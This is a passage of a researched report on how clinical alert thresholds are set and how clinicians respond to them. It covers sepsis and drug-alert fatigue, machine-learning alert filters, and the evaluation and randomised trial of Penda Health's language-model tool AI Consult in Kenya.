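A committee that buys its model has to start with the vendor's predictions. In 2019 the sepsis committee at Saint Louis University Hospital was using a report in which Epic forecast a positive predictive value of 16% at a threshold of 4% and 50% at a threshold of 40%. The committee planned to try 6% and compare the results with the forecast. According to CAP Today's *Using predictive analytics to gauge sepsis risk* (2019), it tracked how often the alert fired in each part of the hospital and how often staff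 responded within 30 minutes. They did so about 50% to 60% of the time.

Reviewing the alerts may also show that the threshold is only part of the problem. At Mott Children's Hospital in Michigan, a team found that its intensive care unit's sepsis alert fired more than twice as often as it should. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* reports that the team came to doubt its original threshold and also found that routine breathing treatments had set off about 15% of the alerts. Raising the threshold might remove many of those false alerts but also miss some children with sepsis. Programming the system to ignore readings taken during a breathing treatment could remove the same alerts with much less risk.

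## Medication alerts: what too many warnings do to clinicians

Hospital software warned doctors about drug conflicts long before it warned them about sepsis. When a prescriber enters an order, the software checks it against the patient's other drugs and recorded allergies, and shows a warning if it finds a possible conflict. Most of these systems follow fixed rules and don't calculate a score, so a hospital sets them by choosing which severity levels will interrupt the prescriber. That choice works like a decision threshold, which is higher when the software shows only "severe" interactions than when it also shows "intermediate" ones.

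### How a hospital sets its drug alerts

*The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) describes how three organisations shaped the drug interaction alerts at Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center, a 400-bed hospital in Baltimore, in 2013. First DataBank, a company that licenses drug information, graded each pair of interacting drugs as contraindicated, severe, intermediate or mild. The hospital's record system, made by Meditech, merged the top two grades, which left three levels. The hospital chose to interrupt prescribers for severe and intermediate interactions but not for mild ones, and made no other changes to the database. All the warnings for an order appeared in one window, in the same font and colour, and the prescriber had to click "Override" or "Erase Order" to continue.

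Allergy alerts depend on how the database groups drugs. At the University of Alabama at Birmingham's hospital, an alert appears if the new drug is on the patient's allergy list, or is in the same class as a listed drug or a group that might cause a similar reaction. Prescribing codeine to a patient with a recorded morphine allergy therefore triggers an alert. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, found that only 9.7% of the hospital's allergy alerts in 2023 were for the exact drug on the list.

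Database companies grade the severity of each drug pair for a generic situation because they don't have the patient's clinical details, according to *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support*. The grade is not a probability of harm. The experts consulted for that work thought severity should reflect the risks and benefits of giving the drugs together, which vary with the patient and the disease. One argued that a pair should count as more severe when an easy alternative exists. The experts did not reach a consensus on how many severity levels there should be.

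### Why the defaults lean towards warning

A company that grades the severity of an interaction between two drugs without seeing the patient has reason to grade it for the patients most at risk. Hospitals could correct for this, but reviewing alerts one by one may take more work than smaller hospitals can do, and clinicians disagree about which alerts matter. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* adds that hospitals might worry about the legal consequences of switching alerts off.

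It is unclear how much this worry affects hospitals' settings, but the incentives favour more alerts. If a drug interaction harms a patient after the hospital has switched off the relevant alert, a lawyer can point to that decision. If the alert appeared and a doctor overrode it along with dozens of others that day, the hospital can point to a record of the warning. An extra alert can therefore protect the people who configure the system while leaving the prescriber with more of the blame. Prescribers also lose time dealing with the extra alerts, and patients bear any harm that results when a doctor misses an important warning among trivial ones.

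Some alerts have little to do with safety. In *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, Takizawa, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) surveyed doctors and dentists at Gunma University Hospital in Japan. Respondents most disliked an alert telling them that pharmacists had stopped checking prescriptions for the day, followed by a warning that the hospital would receive less money for a prescription of seven or more drugs. Takizawa and colleagues blame departments that work separately and get little feedback from physicians.

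### What override rates measure

Clinicians override most drug alerts. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of interaction alerts and estimated an average override rate of 79.8%, with studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. At the Alabama hospital, prescribers overrode 98.9% of 101,492 allergy alerts in one year.

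These rates don't prove fatigue, because a fully attentive doctor should override a bad alert. In *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients*, a Swedish study, only one alert in eleven justified any action before the patient's next regular visit, so a doctor who responded perfectly would override the other 91%. Those alerts concerned problems that doctors were already managing or that didn't matter for that patient.

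Researchers therefore ask reviewers, often pharmacists, to judge from patients' records whether each override was appropriate. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), a review of 23 studies, reports that the share judged appropriate ranged from 63% to 100% for allergy alerts and from 0% to 95% for interaction alerts. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. Reviewers within each study usually agreed with one another, but each study had its own criteria, so much of the variation may come from the criteria rather than the doctors. Five of the 23 studies in the 2020 review looked for adverse drug events after inappropriate overrides, and all five reported an increase.

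In the Alabama data, prescribers overrode 98.5% of alerts for potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of the rest. The seriousness of the warning made almost no difference, which is a better sign of inattention than the override rate itself. Some physicians told the researchers that they could predict when a false alert would appear and would choose a meaningless reason for overriding it, such as the default option. But 70% of the alerts were for drugs the patient had already received, so many of the overrides were probably right.

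Some clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described less fatigue from poor alerts because they had stopped relying on them. But this doesn't make the patient any safer if one of the alerts is correct.

### Overload or learned disregard

Too many warnings could reduce clinicians' attention in at least two ways. One is overload, where clinicians have too much information and too little time to pick out what matters. Another is learned disregard, where they notice that an alert is usually wrong and respond to it about as often as it proves right. Removing almost any alerts or lightening the workload should help with overload, but fixing learned disregard requires more accurate alerts.

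Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, looked for both patterns in the records of 112 primary care clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York City. The data cover January 2010 to June 2013 and include about 326,000 alerts for drug interactions and allergies, and 1.27 million reminders about care such as vaccines and cancer screening. The researchers couldn't review so many alerts by hand to see which were useful, so they used repetition as a substitute, counting an alert as a repeat if the same clinician had already seen it for the same patient that year.

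The table compares clinicians above and below the median on each measure. The rate ratio is the factor by which acceptance changed with each step, after adjustment for the other measures.

| Measure for each clinician | Reminders accepted, below median | Reminders accepted, above median | Rate ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders per visit | 26.7% | 15.8% | 0.70 (0.60 to 0.82) per extra reminder |
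| Share of reminders that were repeats | 25.4% | 17.0% | 0.90 (0.86 to 0.95) per 5 percentage points |
| Visits per year | 20.6% | 21.8% | 1.01 (1.00 to 1.02) per 100 visits |
| Drug alerts per visit | 19.8% | 22.7% | 1.91 (1.39 to 2.64) per extra alert |

Acceptance fell 30% with each extra reminder per visit, which fits overload. The effect of repeats fits learned disregard, although Ancker and colleagues count uninformative alerts as part of overload. The number of visits made no difference, so being busy in general doesn't seem to explain the overrides. Clinicians who received more drug alerts accepted more reminders (last row), which is hard to reconcile with overload. Ancker and colleagues suspect that something they didn't measure, such as patients taking many drugs, explains this.

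The data on drug alerts were much less informative because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, and the median clinician accepted none, so acceptance had almost no room to fall. The estimated rate ratio for repeats was 0.84, similar to that for reminders, but the interval ran from 0.68 to 1.03, which includes no effect. Nurse practitioners were more than four times as likely as physicians to accept a drug alert, but they still accepted only 0.9%.

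The causation could also be reversed, with clinicians seeing more reminders, and more repeats, because they ignore them. A reminder about an overdue vaccine, for example, will probably keep appearing until someone gives the vaccine. An analysis of past records can't separate these explanations, though a randomised trial could.

Ancker and colleagues also tested whether familiarity alone makes alerts less effective. They followed six new reminders for at least six months each. Acceptance of only one, a flu vaccine reminder, fell after an early peak, probably because more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. In an earlier study, doctors' response to alerts asking them to recruit patients for a clinical trial did fall, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

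Clinicians can keep accepting well-targeted drug alerts for years. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them slower to break the drugs down. Clinicians accepted 60% of these alerts in 2020, 66% in 2022 and 60% in 2024. They accepted only 40% when the patient had taken such a painkiller before, which suggests that they were considering the patient and not just responding automatically.

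### Severity tiers

One remedy is to make serious warnings harder to dismiss than minor ones. Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*, compared two academic hospitals that used the same service to check for drug interactions. One displayed alerts differently according to severity and blocked the most dangerous orders, while the other displayed every alert the same way. Across 71,350 alerts over a year, prescribers complied with 29% at the tiered hospital and 10% at the other.

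Compliance with the most severe alerts was 100% at the tiered hospital, because prescribers were blocked from going ahead with those orders, and 34% at the other. Moderately severe alerts are better evidence about attention, because prescribers could still override them. Compliance with those was 29% at the tiered hospital and 10% at the other. But the hospitals had different staff and ordering systems, so tiering may not explain the whole gap. Paterno and colleagues measured compliance, not harm to patients.

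More recent figures come from a hospital where pharmacists can assign each type of prescribing problem to one of three levels. According to *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, the system stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions it flagged at the mandatory level, 54.2% at the warning level and 1.0% at the reminder level. Moving a problem to the reminder level is almost the same as switching its alert off, though it may still leave a record that the prescriber saw a warning.

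Even alerts in the highest severity category can be mostly noise. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 "very severe" alerts. Pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of them. About half of the alerts were for two kinds of blood thinner prescribed together, and many false alerts arose because the software looked for overlapping drugs over too long a period. Raising the severity threshold wouldn't have removed these alerts, because they were already in the highest category.

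### What happened when hospitals switched alerts off

Bayview raised its alert threshold in January 2014. Its medication safety committee had seen data showing that prescribers rarely accepted alerts, and knew that prescribers at other hospitals saw far fewer. It proposed dropping alerts for intermediate interactions, which made up about three quarters of all interaction alerts, and the hospital's pharmacy committee agreed. Staff learned of the change by email. The share of drug orders that triggered any alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%, and the share of orders with alerts that prescribers erased rose from 5.3% to 7.4%.

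The researchers also looked separately at orders with only one alert, because it is unclear which alert led a prescriber to erase an order that had several. The table covers the five months before and after the change.

| Type of alert | Alerts before | Accepted before | Alerts after | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 19,217 | 398 (2.1%) | 4,461 | 175 (3.9%) |
| Duplicate drug | 18,544 | 1,429 (7.7%) | 23,290 | 1,799 (7.7%) |
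| Drug allergy | 2,274 | 486 (21.4%) | 2,199 | 394 (17.9%) |

The acceptance rate for interaction alerts nearly doubled, but the number accepted fell by more than half, so prescribers erased 223 fewer orders in response to these warnings. Some of those orders may have been dangerous and others reasonable, but the study didn't measure adverse drug events, so there is no way to know which from its data. The higher rate also may not mean that prescribers paid closer attention to the alerts. If prescribers had always accepted 3.9% of severe alerts and a smaller share of intermediate ones, removing the intermediate ones would have produced the same increase.

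The other two rows, for duplicate and allergy alerts, are a better test of overload. After most of the interaction alerts had gone, acceptance of duplicate alerts didn't change, and acceptance of allergy alerts fell slightly. If the number of warnings had been wearing prescribers down, they should have paid more attention to both. Five months may be too short for habits to recover, and 16% of orders still triggered an alert. But the result fits learned disregard better than overload, because the remaining alerts were no more accurate than before.

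Gunma University Hospital removed alerts about prescriptions with seven or more drugs and notices that a drug was "powerful", sparing its doctors about 13,000 interruptions a month. In a survey beforehand, which only a quarter of the staff answered, 81% of respondents called the number of alerts excessive and 55% admitted to sometimes dismissing them unread. After the removal, the share of prescriptions containing powerful drugs began to decline, while the share with seven or more drugs rose by about half a percentage point. Takizawa and colleagues describe prescribing as not significantly altered, but their analysis found both changes statistically significant. They observed no harm to patients, but they analysed prescribing rates, not injuries.

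A randomised trial in nine Dutch intensive care units gives stronger evidence for selective alerts. The units switched in random order to a system that warned only about drug interactions that are high-risk in intensive care. After the switch, patients received 26.2 high-risk combinations per 1,000 drug doses, down from 35.6. The reduction was 12% after adjustment for other differences. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Tailored Computerized Decision Support Systems Improve Outcomes for ICU Patients, Study Suggests* (2024) reports that monitoring also improved when doctors couldn't avoid such a combination, and that patients spent less time in intensive care. However, four of the units had no interaction alerts before the trial, so the 12% combines the effect of removing poor alerts in five units with the effect of adding good ones in the other four.

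The benefit of medication alerts is uncertain, so it is hard to say how much protection a hospital loses by switching them off. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, pooled eight studies, seven of them randomised trials, with a total of 43,413 patients. The alerts changed prescribing modestly but did not significantly reduce the harmful interactions they were meant to prevent. The odds ratio was 0.86, with an interval from 0.56 to 1.34, so the true effect could be a large benefit or none.

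Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025) report more positive results in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*. Of the 69 studies they reviewed, 58 found better prescribing, and seven of the ten that measured patient outcomes found an improvement. They included many kinds of prescribing alert and counted how many studies were favourable, so their results don't contradict the finding that interaction alerts in particular have no proven benefit for patients. Very few studies measure harm, and only five of the 44 that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed assessed clinical outcomes.

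### Machine-learning filters

Severity levels don't account for differences between patients. A machine-learning filter can use the rest of the record to select the warnings worth showing to a particular doctor about a particular patient. Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts*, found ten hospital studies of such methods up to May 2023. The positive predictive value of the alerts ranged from 9% to 100%. Hospitals had put only two of the systems into practice, and nobody had tested any of the ten at an outside hospital.

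One approach is to predict which alerts clinicians will dismiss. Vanderbilt University Medical Center (VUMC) in Tennessee trained a model on two years of responses and turned its predictions into suggested changes to the rules. For example, clinicians were less likely to accept certain alerts for hospice patients, according to VUMC's *AI aids efforts to cut nuisance alerts for health care teams* (2024). A committee can examine and reject a suggestion like this when it is written as a rule. A model that hid alerts automatically would be riskier, because it would learn to hide the ones that doctors wrongly ignore as well as the useless ones. At the Alabama hospital, a model that always predicted an override would be right 98.9% of the time and would switch off every allergy alert.

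When deciding which alerts to suppress, whether the patient has already received the drug may be a safer guide than how clinicians responded to past alerts. Masud and colleagues estimate that their hospital could suppress 52% to 70% of its allergy alerts because the patient had already received the drug. The lower figure is easier to defend because it counts only patients who received the drug after the allergy was recorded. The other 18% of alerts involve patients who had received it only before then, and for some of them that dose may have caused the reaction. Even after a later dose, the lack of a recorded reaction shows that the patient tolerated the drug only if someone would have recorded a bad reaction.

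Another kind of system, such as MedAware, looks for unusual prescriptions instead of filtering existing alerts. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm*, from January 2026, reports that MedAware produced close to 100 times fewer alerts at Sheba Medical Center in Israel than the hospital's older rule-based system, and that these were five times more clinically relevant and caused over eight times as many prescribing changes. The case study does not make clear whether "eight times" is a rate per alert. If it is, MedAware prompted less than a tenth as many changes in total as the old system. In a separate study at two Boston medical centres, the existing software would not have raised 68.2% of MedAware's alerts. Because the two kinds of system catch different errors, a hospital that replaced its old system with MedAware could lose some useful warnings.

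*Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested a machine-learning system called MedGuard in outpatient care in Taiwan. The system had an alert rate of 2.28%, and doctors accepted 56.55% of the alerts. That acceptance rate is far above the usual rate for drug interaction warnings, but MedGuard's alerts included suggested diagnoses, so accepting one isn't the same as giving up a drug. The study had no comparison group, and its team included staff of AESOP, a technology company.

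Language models can also read the notes that rule-based systems ignore. *A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification* (2026) describes a prescription checker with a sensitivity of 95% and a positive predictive value of 79%. The checker found most of the risks in special groups, such as frail older people or patients with kidney disease, while a rule-based system found none. Without the checker's verification step, sensitivity fell to 76% and positive predictive value to 58%. The paper argues that the full checker's precision will reduce alert fatigue among pharmacists, but accuracy on test cases doesn't show how pharmacists will respond after months of use.

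A filter could also correct the record that causes the false alerts. *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling* discusses software that might suggest downgrading a recorded penicillin allergy after a patient has taken amoxicillin, a related drug, without trouble. Changing the allergy field affects every later prescription, including those written by doctors who never saw the suggestion, whereas hiding an alert affects only one order. According to the review, permitting such changes is as much a governance question as a technical one.

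## AI Consult in Kenya: alert thresholds written into a language model's prompt

Penda Health, a social enterprise with 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a language model during visits to look for clinicians' mistakes, such as missed diagnoses. Fixed rules can check a prescription against a list of drugs, but they are poorly suited to detecting a missed diagnosis. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the patient's record to OpenAI's GPT-4o and shows the result as green, yellow or red. Penda sets the thresholds between the colours by describing them in words.

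Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship. These officers treat everything from coughs to suspected meningitis, often without a senior colleague to ask.

### From a button to a traffic light

The first version of AI Consult, introduced in February 2024, gave advice only when an officer clicked a button. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that its use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months. Officers tended to skip it when a case looked familiar, and the researchers warn that overconfidence can lead officers to underuse the tool.

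Officers' freedom to reject advice protects patients only if they can tell good advice from bad, and officers who did ask sometimes took bad advice. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had physicians review 1,469 visits in which officers used this version. The physicians found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 of them (7.8%), and officers had followed 67 of these at least partly. Follow-up found no resulting harm to patients. In 62% of all the visits, the officer made no changes in response to the advice.

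The second version, introduced in January 2025, runs automatically (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). Each time an officer finishes entering a section of the record (vital signs and main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or treatment), the software sends GPT-4o the record so far, without the patient's name. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds. Green appears as a tick and yellow as a bell, which the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a window that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, but they can still keep their original decision. If they change it, the software checks again.

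Penda had to get the timing right as well as the thresholds. In early tests the software ran its check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change. In another test, acknowledging one red alert set off a new check of notes the officer was still typing, which could produce a string of needless red alerts.

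### Thresholds written in words

Each of the five stages has its own prompt, the written instructions the model receives with the record. Every prompt defines the three colours and gives examples of each.

| Stage | Red | Yellow |
|---|---|---|
| Vital signs and main complaint | Possible emergency, or all vital signs missing | Some essential vital signs missing |
| Clinical notes | A gap that prevents proper diagnosis, such as no abdominal examination in possible appendicitis | Adequate notes that need more detail |
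| Tests | An essential test missing, or a clearly inappropriate one ordered | A test of doubtful value ordered |
| Diagnosis | A diagnosis that doesn't fit the findings, or an important one missing | A plausible diagnosis that needs confirming |
| Treatment | An unsafe or unnecessary drug, such as an antibiotic for a confirmed viral illness | An acceptable drug that isn't the first choice |

Penda adjusted these definitions by testing them with clinicians. It included examples to make missing vital signs trigger red alerts, because the choice of tests and the diagnosis depend on these signs. It became more lenient about gaps in the patient's history. Early versions raised many red alerts for missing details, which Korom and colleagues accept were "not unreasonable", but acting on all of them would have required officers to change their note-taking too much. The later prompt therefore reserves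 red for serious gaps and excludes others, such as a missing sexual history in a patient with a mild sore throat.

This was a judgement about harm and benefit, like the choice of a threshold for a tumour score, but Penda made it without quantifying either. It relied on staff tests, surveys, group discussions and observation of officers at work. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) reports, for example, that Penda learned the tool was raising alerts about missing blood pressure readings for children, which the clinics don't routinely take. The published prompt now states that blood pressure is not expected in children under 12.

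Officers could also rate each response with a thumbs up or down. About 13% of their ratings were negative in the first two weeks, and later between 4% and 7% were negative each week. But officers rated only one response in eight, and ratings can't reveal a problem that both the officer and the model missed. Korom and colleagues report no comparison of sensitivity and specificity under different prompt wordings.

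Unlike a single number, written thresholds can also contradict each other. In the prompt for vital signs, one line assigns yellow to a breathing complaint if the officer hasn't recorded the patient's oxygen level or breathing rate. Another line and one of the examples assign red for the same omission. Two children with the same complaint and the same missing measurement could therefore get different colours.

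### What a new prompt or model does to the operating point

A hospital with a numerical sepsis score can count how many past patients each threshold would have flagged. AI Consult gives only a colour, so Penda can't raise its threshold by a small, known amount. It has to rewrite a definition or an example in the prompt and see what changes. New wording may change which problems the model ranks as most serious, as well as how serious a problem must be to turn red. A change in ranking moves the tool to a different ROC curve, not just to another point on the same one. Obong'o and colleagues report that when Penda's team tested the first version, overly detailed prompts made the model's answers less accurate and less useful.

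Replacing the model can change the operating point even if the prompt stays the same. "Serious or critical omission" has no fixed meaning, so a more cautious model might mark as red what GPT-4o marks as yellow. Updates to tuberculosis software also shifted its scores, but programmes could respond by choosing a new cutoff score. Korom and colleagues call AI Consult "model-agnostic" because Penda can easily plug in another model, but the thresholds would need testing again.

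The model may already have changed between Penda's two main studies. OpenAI says the 2025 quality improvement study used an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The later randomised trial, which Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, used a "May 2025 release", although the trial began enrolling patients in April. Neither study was designed to measure the effect of changing versions.

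Penda can test a change in "shadow mode", in which the software records the colours without showing them to officers. This would show how often a new prompt or model produces red alerts, but not how many of them are correct or which problems it misses. Experts would have to review visits of every colour to find that out. The trial researchers have published their prompt and plan to release anonymised records, with the model's colours and experts' ratings, for 2,000 visits. Other researchers could then run the same records through a different model and measure how the errors change.

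No regulator has to approve such a change, because Kenya's medical device regulator, the Pharmacy and Poisons Board, decided that AI Consult was outside its remit. Penda could therefore correct the blood pressure alerts during the first month of use, whereas the maker of IDx-DR would probably need a new FDA submission to change its threshold substantially. But no outside body checks whether a more lenient prompt makes the tool miss serious problems more often. Officers can dismiss an alert but can't change the thresholds, and patients don't see the colours.

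### Fewer errors in the notes

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its clinical officers at 15 clinics and ran it in shadow mode for the others. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, but their two groups, of 20,589 and 18,990, add up to 39,579. OpenAI's web page lists 20,859 visits for the first group, which would bring the sum to 39,849, so the reported total probably comes from two swapped digits.

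A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. The main results start from 1 March, after officers had a month to get used to the tool. The error rates in the table are implied by the published reductions.

| Type of error | Visits with an error, no AI Consult | Visits with an error, AI Consult | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
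|---|---|---|---|
| History | 28% | 19% | 32% (22 to 41) |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1 to 19) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7 to 24) |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 13% (7 to 18) |

The panel still found a treatment error in half of the visits where the officer had AI Consult, but its physicians didn't judge errors consistently. When two of them rated the same visit, their agreement on whether there was an error was only 0.22 to 0.29, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The physicians didn't know which group a visit belonged to, so their disagreements shouldn't have favoured either group.

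A larger concern is that the ratings were based on notes rather than on the patients themselves. AI Consult encourages officers to write more, and by the end of the study their typical note was about 600 characters long, compared with 490 in the other group. A fuller note can earn a better rating even if the care is the same. Longer notes probably don't explain all of the improvement, because the share of visits with inappropriate medication also fell, from 59% to 52%. But officers missed a relevant additional diagnosis about as often with the tool (27.0% of visits) as without it (26.7%). Penda's prompt specifically calls for a red alert when anaemia or malnutrition is missed, so writing a rule into the prompt does not guarantee that officers will make fewer errors of that kind.

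Patients whose officers had AI Consult didn't report clearly better results. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of them were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference could easily be chance, and fewer than 40% of patients answered the follow-up call. The typical consultation was also longer with AI Consult, at 16.4 minutes instead of 13.0, which matters when other patients are waiting.

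OpenAI funded the study, selected the physicians on the panel and took part in the analysis. Seven of the 18 authors worked at OpenAI and ten at Penda. Random assignment and blind ratings limit the bias this could cause, but both organisations had an interest in a good result.

### The "left in red" rate

Penda's managers tracked the officers' responses with a single figure, the "left in red" rate. A visit counted as left in red if the last check in any category was red. Shadow mode provided the same figure for officers without access, which showed how often visits ended in red when nobody saw the alerts.

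At first the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups. Showing officers the alerts made almost no difference, for several reasons. The software slowed down when many officers used it at once, so some alerts came too late, and red windows didn't always appear. Some officers wrote their notes after the patient had already gone to collect medicine. Others ignored the alerts because they didn't realise how important they were, according to OpenAI.

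Penda reviewed the red alerts and judged them generally good, so it worked mainly on changing how officers responded to them. By contrast, the Baltimore hospital whose drug alerts were being ignored had switched most of them off. Penda made the software faster and coached officers to write their notes during the visit. Experienced colleagues explained how the tool had helped them, and each officer received their own "left in red" rate and saw which tenth of their peers it placed them in. The rate fell to 20% among officers with AI Consult and stayed at about 40% among the others.

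Because Penda repaired the software, revised the prompts and coached officers within a few weeks, the study can't show how much of the fall came from coaching. The physicians' ratings suggest that care improved too. AI Consult reduced treatment errors by 4% in the first month and by 13% afterwards, though the intervals overlap. But the officers with the highest "left in red" rates got worse again towards the end, and Korom and colleagues suspect that these officers had lost interest in the tool.

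Officers with the tool also began to trigger fewer red alerts. The share of their visits in which the first check in any category was red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed between 45% and 50% for officers without the tool. Those with the tool may have become better clinicians, learned what a note must include to avoid a red alert, or both. Even 35% of visits is a lot for a colour meant for safety-critical problems.

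The left in red rate has a weakness as a target because it treats every red alert as correct. One officer complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. An officer who rightly ignores such an alert gets a worse score, and might give in next time because it is easier. Penda could also lower the rate without improving care by making its prompt more lenient.

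Korom and colleagues also had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rate the notes. Its ratings showed 22% fewer treatment errors with AI Consult, while the physicians' ratings showed 13% fewer. The researchers suggest that the tool may have led officers to write notes that a language model would rate highly.

Penda's safety team reviewed two deaths during the study and judged both potentially preventable if the officers had seen and followed AI Consult's red alerts. One patient was a young adult with chest pain, whose officer didn't have AI Consult. The software recorded several red alerts for this patient, but nobody could see them. The other was an infant with low oxygen, whose officer had the tool but may not have seen its red alerts, because they didn't appear reliably that early in the study.

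### The randomised trial

The trial began four days after the first study ended and ran from 22 April to 16 July 2025 at all 16 clinics. Agweyu and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial. Two of the authors hold stock options in Penda.

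The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Kenyan family physicians decided which cases counted as failures without knowing whether the officer had used AI Consult. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds ratio was 0.77, which favours AI Consult, with an interval from 0.55 to 1.08.

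The raw and adjusted figures probably differ in direction because the two groups of patients were spread unevenly across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI Consult and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment failed more often at the clinics where most patients were in the AI group, the raw totals would make the tool look worse than it was.

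| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 8 of 200 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 2 of 200 (1.0%) | 15 of 1,000 (1.5%) |
| Both clinics | 32 of 1,200 (2.7%) | 23 of 1,200 (1.9%) |

The failure rate with AI is lower at each clinic but higher overall, because most of the AI group went to the clinic with more failures. Comparing patients within each clinic removes this distortion, so the adjusted result is the better guide. The estimates for 14 of the 16 real clinics favoured AI Consult, but the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average, so this agreement is weaker support than it seems.

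The adjusted result is still uncertain, with an interval that runs from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher, or from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a drop in failures from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Some officers in the group without the tool may also have used it in the earlier study and kept what they had learned, which would make the two groups more alike.

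Officers with AI Consult wrote better notes. In 2,000 visits that experts reviewed, they had 74% higher odds of a better rating for their diagnosis and 71% higher odds for their treatment plan. They received no extra incentives to use the tool. A typical consultation took 11 minutes in both groups, unlike in the first study, where visits with the tool were longer.

Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, says AI "can be integrated safely into real clinical workflows" in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Reviewers linked none of the trial's 33 serious adverse events to the tool, which supports his claim for common problems, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

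### Good advice that officers only partly followed

The trial's experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated the advice in 91.8% of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and in 4.2% as somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought 71.6% of these decisions were unjustified. Even if those included every decision to follow the advice fully, at least 65% of the remaining decisions were unjustified in the experts' view.

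This differs from drug alerts, which clinicians often have good reason to override. If the experts are right, making red alerts rarer would remove mostly sound advice. But they judged whether the advice was safe and appropriate, not whether the problem was serious enough to interrupt the officer. A suggestion to record one more examination finding could be safe and appropriate without justifying an interruption. The 91.8% is therefore not the positive predictive value of a red alert for a serious error.

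It also doesn't cover problems the tool missed, because the experts chose only from visits with red alerts. Korom and colleagues provide some evidence on missed problems in the first study, where they compared the physicians' ratings with the last colour in each category, including colours that officers without access never saw.

| Type of error | Error rate when red | When yellow | When green |
|---|---|---|---|
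| History | 33% | 23% | 15% |
| Tests | 29% | 33% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |

The colours separated better visits from worse ones for history, diagnosis and treatment, but not for tests. Even so, about a fifth of the diagnoses and a third of the treatments marked green had an error. Some of these apparent errors may reflect disagreements among the physicians.

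The published intervals also allow an estimate of how many visits had each colour, which gives a rough operating point. For diagnosis, about 11% of visits ended red, and they contained about 16% of the errors. About 55% of the errors were in yellow visits and 28% in green ones. The sensitivity of the first alerts may have been higher, because officers with AI Consult had corrected some of the mistakes by the last check.

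Most of the remaining diagnostic errors were therefore in visits with a yellow bell, which officers are free to ignore. If Penda rewrote its prompt so that every yellow diagnosis became red, red alerts would cover about 72% of the remaining errors instead of 16%. But officers would have to stop and acknowledge a red window about the diagnosis in nearly six in ten visits.

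## ChatGPT Health and the US rules of 2026: advice whose caution the vendor sets

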